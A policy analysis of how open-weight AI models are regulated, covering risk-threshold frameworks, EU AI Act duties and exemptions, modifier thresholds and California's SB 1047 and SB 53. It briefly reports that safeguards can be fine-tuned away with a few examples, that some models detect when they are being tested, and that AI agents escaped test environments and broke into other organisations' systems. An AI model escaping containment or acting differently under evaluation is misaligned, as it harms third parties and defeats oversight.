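
A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues want assessors to reach one overall judgement rather than set a separate test for each dimension. For the threat source, they distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. These groups affect one another, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download without special skill.

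The judgement puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided the risk would stay broadly acceptable even if someone uncensored the model or fine-tuned it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or staggers the release, perhaps by offering the model only as a service or giving vetted researchers access first. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model whose weights are already public turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can do little, and hosts and defenders have to respond instead.

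Tse and colleagues' case for a lower threshold for open models follows from the first two dimensions. If an open and a closed model have the same capability, more people can misuse the open one, and they can do it where nobody is watching. The same capability therefore carries more risk when the model is open. The framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be.

Any threshold for an open model would depend on which version the assessors test. Imagine that a regulator considers a closed model dangerous once it scores 60 on some test. An open model scores 50 as released, and 62 after a determined attacker has fine-tuned it. The regulator could test the fine-tuned version against the usual threshold of 60, or the released version against a lower threshold of 48. Either approach would classify the model as dangerous. Testing the fine-tuned version against the lower threshold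 would count the effect of fine-tuning twice. The developer's inability to monitor users or withdraw the model may still justify a threshold below 60 for the fine-tuned version, but that would need its own evidence.

Societal resilience is harder to define precisely. The idea is sensible, because a model's knowledge of viruses becomes less dangerous if companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. Tse and colleagues say that the same capability could fall above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it. But an open release reaches every society at once, so a developer in a well-defended country might rate a model green when it would be yellow somewhere with older computers and fewer security staff.

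Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some warning but did not settle whether publishing the weights was safe. In September, Anthropic was still calling the model a major cyberattack risk.

### Tiers of access

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed sorting the ways of releasing models into tiers, whereas most laws sort the models themselves and then attach duties. Most models would remain open to everyone. A model that crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Other people could work with a risky model in a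 sandbox, a closed environment where they could run it without receiving the weights. If no form of release was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

The two restricted channels offer quite different protection. A vetted researcher who downloads the weights can leak them or have them stolen, which would make the model as open as any other. A sandbox avoids this but rules out some research that needs the weights, and it costs money to run. Özcan and colleagues accept that these arrangements need continuing investment and expect developers who believe in openness to provide it.

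Neither proposal sets a numerical threshold that a regulator could enforce now. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The proposals differ more over who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would require a developer to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it openly. Tse and colleagues ask the developer to weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit, and they accept that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model.

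### When a similar model is already available

Both proposals face the marginal-risk objection, that holding a model back achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one.

Under the framework proposed by Tse and colleagues, developers should compare a new model with existing tools and with closed models, then match their precautions to the result. A model beyond the closed frontier would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring; one level with the frontier would need standardised tests; and one well below it would need only lighter measures. This is proportionate at any given time, but the frontier moves, so an ability that called for an outside audit one year might need only light measures the next because closed models had improved. Tse and colleagues suggest reviewing the cumulative trend from time to time, which would help if the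 reviewers judged it against fixed limits.

The objection is a bigger problem for Özcan and colleagues, who would keep an unsafe model unreleased regardless of what other developers publish. In their own example, Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 in 2025 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers need common standards, but a critic could conclude from the same example that keeping Opus 4's weights private protected nobody.

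The critic would need better evidence, though, because general benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores do not match Anthropic's undisclosed tests. A developer that relies on marginal risk should have to show that the older model is equally useful for causing the harm in question, and even then the argument covers only that release.

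SB 53 contains a narrower version of the same idea. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next. But even if a rival's open model really has made the information easy to obtain, a developer can't use that fact to qualify for the exclusion.

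Openness gives regulators little reason to change the compute thresholds. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how much compute was used to train it, and a lower threshold for open models would include many harmless ones while still missing distilled ones. Openness is a much stronger reason to change capability thresholds, because the same score can indicate a different level of risk when users can retrain the model and nobody can withdraw it. If a model offers nothing beyond what people can already download, putting it in a higher tier would provide little protection unless that tier also covered the models already available.

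### What capability tests would need

A test for this purpose has to cover modified versions of the model as well as the one the developer publishes. Tse and colleagues point out that asking a model questions and reading its answers gives only a lower bound on its capabilities. Assessors can get closer to the upper bound by altering the weights, which requires full access to the model. They would have to consider fine-tuning, merging, compression and direct editing, among other methods, and report how uncertain the result is.

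Assessors also need to decide in advance what result would matter. They should specify a threat, such as a small team trying to produce a known pathogen, and ask how much further the model would get that team than the tools it already has. "Good at biology" is too vague to put a model in a tier. Specialists can disagree even about a specific threat. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies report concentrated on specialised design tools and was fairly reassuring, while the report from the research organisation RAND looked at general language models and raised much greater concern. According to both, making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise. A tier based on only one of the reports could have missed the danger described in the other.

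Some models can now tell when they are being tested, so a low score may understate what a model can do. Results also go out of date as models change, so Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change to a model's training data, training methods or architecture, the tools it can use, or how it is released. Heron's developer can manage this, but nobody has the staff to retest every derivative.

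Someone other than the developer should be able to check the results. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit the company to publishing one.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how simple a definition is to apply, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell before training if it will cover them. Capability tests do badly on the last criterion because nobody can test a model before it is trained. Compute is therefore likely to remain the first filter, with regulators using capability tests to decide how to treat the models above the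 threshold. Small, distilled models would still fall outside the definitions unless the state could also cover models based on their test results, as the European Commission already can.

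## What must the developer of an open model do under EU law?

Heron was trained with 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so EU law treats it as a general-purpose model without systemic risk unless the European Commission decides otherwise. Its developer can therefore avoid some documentation duties by publishing the weights under a suitable licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

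The AI Act places these duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Giving the model away counts as putting it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, and so does uploading it to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer is then the provider, and the site that stores the files is not. The duties apply wherever the developer is based.

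A developer outside the EU can avoid the duties by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of its model in the EU. If a company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A developer that earns little in Europe gives up little revenue this way, but it leaves the documentation to a company that did not train the model.

### The ordinary duties

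The European Commission's *Article 53* page, current to 27 July 2026, sets out four duties. Heron's developer would have to document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this documentation to regulators on request. It would also have to give companies that want to build Heron into their products enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and meet their own obligations. According to the Commission's FAQ, the documentation for regulators covers the computing and energy used, while the information for companies covers intended tasks, technical requirements and the origin of the training data.

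The developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law generally lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, so the developer needs a reliable way to find and respect such reservations. The developer must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

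Article 54 adds that a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting the model on the market. An open release removes some of these duties, but only below the systemic-risk tier:

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
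| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| Notifying the Commission | Does not apply | Required |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Required |

The Act justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that open models contribute to research and economic growth, and partly on the grounds that they are transparent. But the Commission acknowledges that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so the duties on those two subjects remain. Weights do not reveal the developer's test results either, yet the exemption covers the document that would contain them. The two-person firm that fine-tunes Heron can run its own tests, but it has no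 right under Article 53 to the builders' documentation.

### What counts as open

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also explain when a release qualifies. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use and change the model, and pass it on with or without changes. The developer may ask for credit and may require people to share copies and derivatives on the same or comparable terms. It may also check the identity of people who download the model, if the checks are reasonable and do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country.

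If Heron comes with a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, people can sell it, retrain it or put it in a closed product, as long as they keep the required notices. Such a licence clearly meets the licence condition.

Use restrictions are harder to judge. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, but the guidelines allow specific safety terms against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A clause against using Heron to design weapons would probably pass. A ban on all medical use probably would not, because it would stop the clinics from using Heron to book appointments as well as to give dangerous advice. The Linux Foundation's framework excludes BLOOM because its licence restricts use, but BLOOM might still qualify in the EU, depending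 on how the Commission judged each restriction.

Suppose that anyone may use Heron for free except companies with more than 500 million monthly users, which must ask for a separate licence. Heron would not qualify for the open-source exemption, even though the restriction would affect only a handful of companies, because the guidelines rule out restrictions based on the number of users. If the large companies also had to pay, the licence would fail the test on monetisation too. In either case, Heron's developer would have to prepare both sets of documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

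A developer can fail the monetisation test without charging an upfront price. It loses the exemption if users must buy support to get access to the model, or if it offers the model only on its own website and makes visitors pay or watch advertisements. It also loses the exemption if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless it uses the data strictly for security and makes no money from it. Optional paid extras are allowed, so Heron's developer could sell technical help or a premium version with more features, as long as the open model stayed free and fully usable without them.

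The developer must also publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. That information must cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what others need to build it into a system. These conditions require much less disclosure than the Open Source AI Definition, since a developer can meet them without releasing any training code. A developer that first offers a model only as a service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cannot claim the exemption until it publishes the weights.

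### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Publishing weights can replace some documentation because it lets other people inspect the model. But it does not make the model less dangerous, and the developer gives up control of it. Under the Act, an open licence alone therefore does not exempt the developer of a systemic-risk model from providing regulators with full documentation and a contact in the EU.

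A developer just below the line may owe only a copyright policy and a data summary, while one just above it has every duty in the table. If the Commission moved Heron into the top tier after its release, the developer would take on safety duties for a model it could no longer control.

*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder, and that the choice would decide how the company files in Europe. Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude, so the model is very likely to be in the systemic-risk tier, where an open release does not reduce the paperwork. The choice may therefore matter less than the article suggests.

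### Safety duties without sight of the users

The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using the model.

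The remaining duties are to report serious incidents without undue delay and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to people's health and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the model caused them only indirectly. The developer of an open model has no logs of other people's use, so it has to rely on others to tell it about such incidents.

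Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, as published in July 2025, developers can look for incidents without seeing users' conversations, by checking news and police reports, research papers, online forums and incident databases. They should also make it easy for modifiers, product builders and users to report problems. The chapter suggests holding back the weights at first as one possible precaution. Signatories have to protect the weights from theft only until they publish them.

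This makes the duties workable for the developer of an open model but does not make up for the lost oversight. Public reports are more likely to cover accidents at a clinic than fraud that nobody has traced to a model.

### Who has signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. A later list on the European Commission's page for the Code has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of these companies publish open models, such as Amazon's Ergo and OpenAI's gpt-oss. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. TechInformed reported that xAI criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach".

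Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese companies were among the first signatories, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the later list. The Code therefore has little direct effect on the companies that make most of the strongest open models.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code keeps all its legal duties and has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, including questions about changes made over a model's lifetime. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in recognition of commitments they have carried out.

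### When an exemption encourages openness

The exemption gives developers a reason to publish their weights, but perhaps not a strong one. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a rule would change whether a developer publishes. The setting is a game between a "generalist", which trains a base model, and a "specialist", which fine-tunes it. In the running example, the generalist would be Heron's developer and the specialist would be the two-person firm.

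The two companies first bargain over how to divide the revenue from the finished product. The generalist then chooses how open to make the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the specialist bears more of the cost of running it. The generalist gains reputation and saves on hosting, but has to prepare the release and gives up revenue that a closed model could have earned.

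The regulator has two levers. It sets a threshold for how open a model must be to count as open source, and a penalty that the generalist pays if its model falls short. For the EU, the threshold corresponds to the conditions on licensing, publication and monetisation. The penalty corresponds to the cost of the documentation and the representative, and is not a fine in the usual sense. The generalist's payoff is:

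*payoff = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − penalty if ω is below the threshold*

Here ω is openness, α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning and α₁ its performance afterwards. The generalist's share of the revenue is δ, its gain in reputation is ε, and c is the cost of running the model. The specialist's best choice of final performance is:

*α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2*

If the model is fully closed, ω is zero and fine-tuning adds nothing.

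Qiu and colleagues find that, without regulation, the generalist keeps a weak base model almost completely closed when its performance is 0.1, the reputational gain is 0.1 and the running cost is 0.01. Fine-tuning raises the model's performance only to 0.102, and the payoffs are 0.047 for the generalist and 0.049 for the specialist.

Suppose the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5 and the companies agree on an 80% share for the generalist. According to the formulas, opening the model to that level would raise its performance to about 0.249 and give the generalist 0.061 and the specialist 0.104. But once they had agreed on the share, the generalist could earn 0.079 by closing the model. A penalty of just over 0.018 would make opening it the better choice, so in this case regulation allows the companies to reach a deal that leaves both better off than they would be without regulation.

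A generalist with a stronger base model has more revenue to lose by opening it. A rule can still make the model more open and encourage better fine-tuning, but the specialist then gains at the generalist's expense. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist pays it rather than make the model more open, and both companies end up worse off. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

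If the generalist already meets the threshold, raising it produces more openness, until closing the model becomes more profitable. If the generalist prefers to stay closed, a higher threshold only makes compliance less attractive, so the regulator would need to raise the penalty or lower the threshold. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting penalties to the model's performance.

Preparing some documentation and appointing a representative probably costs little compared with the revenue from a strong closed model, so the EU's exemption from these duties is most likely to influence developers of weaker models, or those that were already close to publishing. The exemption has no influence in the systemic-risk tier, because the developer has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights.

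The model leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know. It generally treats more openness and better performance as good, so it does not weigh the safety risks of a release. It has only one generalist, so it cannot show a company publishing its weights because a rival has done so. Companies may also aim for an official threshold even when the penalty is small, and real negotiations may not follow the model's bargaining rules. The model also reduces openness to one number, although a developer may publish a lot of data under a restrictive licence or very little under a permissive one. The results help explain how a company might respond to a rule, but they do not show whether releasing a particular AI model would make the public safer.

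### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can order a recall too, but a recall of an open model would not reach the copies people have already downloaded.

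Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be more than a small developer earns in a year.

A developer that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. It does not have to retrain the model to undo past decisions where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, and it may leave out training information it cannot recover if it discloses and justifies the gaps. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so that model does not qualify for the later deadline.

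The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowing and reports from companies that build on other developers' models, so the two-person firm could report a problem with Heron.

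Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. An open developer would have difficulty answering the question about monitoring, and theft is a concern only before it publishes the weights.

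Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Open models are not exempt from these duties, so their developers could well have been among the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies had received the safety requests, and Euractiv's report does not name the companies asked about copyright. Meta and Mistral, which both publish open models, did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

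The best-known cases so far involve failures to contain AI agents rather than open releases. In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January, but the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether its rules cover incidents during testing.

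A foreign developer whose open model qualifies for the exemption does not need a representative in the EU. This would make it harder for the Commission to investigate a missing copyright policy or data summary, because the company may have no office, staff or assets there.

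## When does a modifier take on the developer's duties?

The two-person firm that made Heron Clinic has no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models unless its changes make it the provider of a new model. As a rule of thumb, that happens only if a modifier uses more than a third as much computing as it took to train the original, and hardly any fine-tuning uses that much.

The one-third figure comes from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, not the AI Act itself. The Act's preamble mentions that people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one but leaves open when that happens. To decide this, the Commission started from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It concluded that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities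 or systemic risk. Using a third of the original compute is an "indicative criterion" for such a change, so the Commission could in principle depart from it in a particular case.

The threshold is relative because training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same text. Under a fixed threshold, some changes would make the modifier of a large model a provider but not the modifier of a small one.

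The final guidelines made explicit that only outsiders, meaning anyone other than the original developer, can cross the threshold, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the original developer keeps training a model after the main training run, it legally remains the same model, however much computing the extra work takes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore count as a later stage of Kimi K3 if Moonshot built it without another large pre-training run. An outsider who did the same work could become the provider of a new model.

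### Heron Clinic and the one-third threshold

Training Heron took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is about 9.8 × 10²³. Suppose the firm's letters come to 100 million tokens and it trains Heron's 70 billion parameters on them once. By the formula used for risk tiers, that takes:

*6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

The threshold is roughly 23,000 times higher than this. At the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, the fine-tuning would take about 24 chip-hours, and reaching the threshold would take about 550,000. If the average letter is 400 tokens long, the firm has 250,000 letters and would need nearly six billion to reach the threshold.

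The firm can make this comparison only if it knows or can estimate how much computing Heron's developer used. Otherwise, the guidelines provide fallback values:

| What the modifier knows about the original | Threshold for becoming a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training compute, or enough to estimate it | A third of that compute |
| Compute unknown, model without systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
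| Compute unknown, model with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The firm would still be about 800 times below the fallback value for Heron. But suppose a medical publisher trains Heron on 100 billion tokens of journal articles, using 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is above the fallback value but 23 times below the real threshold, so the publisher could become a provider just because it did not know Heron's training compute. That figure belongs in the documentation for regulators, which the developer of an open model like Heron does not have to prepare.

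### What the new provider owes

A modifier that crosses the threshold need only describe its modification in the technical documentation, and its copyright policy and public summary need only cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. The exemptions for open models should apply to it as they do to any other provider. If the medical publisher released its version under a qualifying licence, it would then need only the copyright policy and the summary.

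If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier then also takes on the safety duties of the top tier and must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk.

The guidelines do not limit these safety duties to the modification, and probably could not, because nobody can test a modification separately from the model. The modifier may therefore have to assess risks from training data it has never seen. The modifier can argue in its notification that the new model lacks high-impact capabilities, perhaps because the extra training narrowed what the model can do, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

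### What the threshold misses

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that a criterion for regulating modifiers should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive. The one-third rule is fairly easy to apply when the original model's compute is known, and it covers very few modifiers, but it is a poor proxy for risk and modifiers can get round it.

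A modifier can destroy a model's safeguards with a handful of training examples. Qi and colleagues did so with ten. Small modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine. Most of these raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If the compute used was also below 1%, a modifier could make such a gain with less than about 3% of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

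The guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule about lost safeguards. The general test might cover them, since stripping the safeguards from a systemic-risk model could significantly change its systemic risk. But the European Commission's FAQ treats the compute figure as almost the whole test, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier could also note that the Commission does not let developers leave the top tier by pointing to their safeguards, and argue that if adding safeguards does not change a model's classification, removing them should not change it either.

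The original developer of a systemic-risk model therefore seems to remain responsible for small modifications to it. The Commission describes only large modifications as impossible to foresee, which implies that the developer should anticipate small ones, including the removal of safeguards. Below the top tier, nobody has a safety duty under these rules, including Heron's developer and anyone who publishes a version of Heron that refuses no requests.

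The guidelines do not address chains of modifications either. Suppose five companies work on Heron in turn, and each uses 30% as much computing as all the earlier training put together. No company reaches a third, but the total grows to:

*2.9 × 10²⁴ × 1.3⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

The final model is above the systemic-risk threshold, but none of the five companies has met the criterion for becoming its provider. This calculation compares each company's work with the version it received. The guidelines refer to "the original model" but don't specify which model that is in a chain. Comparing every step with Heron would slow the growth but not prevent it.

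Few companies have that much compute to spare, so this chain is unlikely. In a more realistic one, one person might remove Heron's refusals, another might fine-tune the result on hacking exercises, and another might compress it to run on a home computer. Even their combined compute would be far below a third, so adding it up along the chain would not help.

It is also unclear how the one-third threshold applies to merging, since averaging two sets of weights takes almost no new training. The Commission counts the training of all the weights that went into a merged model when calculating its total compute, but does not explain whether a modifier must count other people's training towards the threshold. If so, a hobbyist who averages two files could become a provider. If not, merging alone will never make anyone a provider, however much the result differs from the original.

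Williams and colleagues also warn that a developer could avoid rules on its own training by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning. The EU guidelines partly prevent this because they count work done on the developer's behalf as the developer's own.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers may become providers as they use more computing power, and says its approach may change as technology and the market develop. It can amend or withdraw the guidelines but has set no date for a review. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no changes in the package that concern those who modify general-purpose models.

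### The case for sparing most modifiers

The European Commission defends the high threshold by saying it lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without too much regulation. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* stressed that many EU businesses do not develop their own models. These businesses would lose the most if every adaptation brought a developer's duties.

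The number of modifiers supports this argument. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. No regulator could examine them all. Compliance also costs small firms proportionally more than large ones, so some small firms would leave the market and others would ignore the law. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm, although they note that harm is difficult to trace to a modification.

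This is a good argument for exempting most modifiers from the developer's duties, but it does not show that compute is the right way to decide who takes them on. A rule aimed at people who deliberately remove safeguards would also exempt the two-person firm.

Lowering the compute threshold would also achieve little below the systemic-risk tier. If someone anonymously published an uncensored version of Heron and the law made him a provider, he would have to document the data he had added, and he would probably not do so. Exempting modifiers below the threshold matters more for systemic-risk models, where a provider would have to test the modified version and reduce its risks.

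### California's two approaches

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have divided responsibility differently. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, had the compute threshold for fine-tuning but not the cost threshold.

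For a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, the fine-tuning threshold was about 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's threshold of one third. But the threshold was a fixed number of operations, so for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations it would have been only 3%.

Below the threshold, SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible. Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the risks from derivatives and later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

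The bill did not ban open models, and it required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But a developer that relied on a dangerous model's safeguards, knowing that others could cheaply remove them, would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care.

The definition of a derivative appears to have contained a drafting error. It covered fine-tuned copies below the compute threshold only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheap fine-tuning, which is enough to remove safeguards.

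The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no separate category for derivatives. Its 10²⁶ threshold covers compute from the original training and from any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes the measure as including both pre-training and later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by leaving out the later stages.

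The law is less clear about outside modifiers. A frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, which most naturally means that a modifier must itself use more than 10²⁶ operations to qualify. If the original developer's computing counted towards the modifier's total, anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model would become a frontier developer, which would fit badly with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies.

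| | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an outside modifier takes on duties | Above a third of the original compute | From 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million | Above 10²⁶ operations of its own, on the likelier reading |
| Compute threshold if the original took 2 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Who deals with smaller modifications | The original developer, as part of its systemic-risk duties | The original developer, through reasonable care over derivatives | Nobody specifically |

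SB 53 regulates developers' changes to their own models. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial and must publish them. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify, so releasing weights counts. The developer does not have to report on what others then do with the weights, unless an unauthorised modification of them leads to death or injury. Modifications that an open licence allows are presumably authorised, so they would not trigger this duty.

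### Comparing the two models' behaviour

A regulator could also compare how the original and modified models behave. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explore this idea in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that represents their own views, not the Commission's. They suggest testing both models and comparing either their scores across a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions. Two versions of Heron might each score 70% on a medical exam but get different questions wrong, and only comparing individual answers would show that difference.

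Testing is slow and expensive, so a regulator might instead use the amount of computing or data as a proxy for the change in behaviour, as the one-third rule does. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend experiments to test how well these measures predict changes in behaviour. They set no threshold because they consider that a legal and political decision, and they do not think there is an objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

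A test of abilities would identify a cheap modification that made Heron much better at hacking. It could miss one that only removed the refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues found that stripping a model's safeguards hardly changed its accuracy. Comparing the original and modified models' answers to individual questions would reveal the missing refusals if the questions included harmful requests. But it would also flag a version fine-tuned to reply in Welsh, so the regulator would have to decide which differences matter for safety.

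Under the AI Act, a modification to a high-risk AI system is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that this test is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, notes a similar difficulty with general-purpose systems.

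Developers cannot easily plan for modifications to a model either. In theory, Heron's developer could calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change the model's behaviour, then assess all the behaviour within that range before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method for doing this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

### Did the modifier change the safeguards?

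Williams and colleagues propose asking first whether the original model is subject to regulation, because in their view duties on modifiers should reinforce the existing rules, not extend them to new models. If it is, a modifier would take on duties by intentionally or knowingly making significant changes to the model's safeguards.

As a backstop, the duties would also apply to a modifier who had other reasons to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. For example, the original developer might have warned against that type of modification, or the new version might be much better at tasks used in high-risk fields. Heavy use of compute could be another sign. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a very high threshold, such as 10% of the one that brings original models under regulation, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP based on the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

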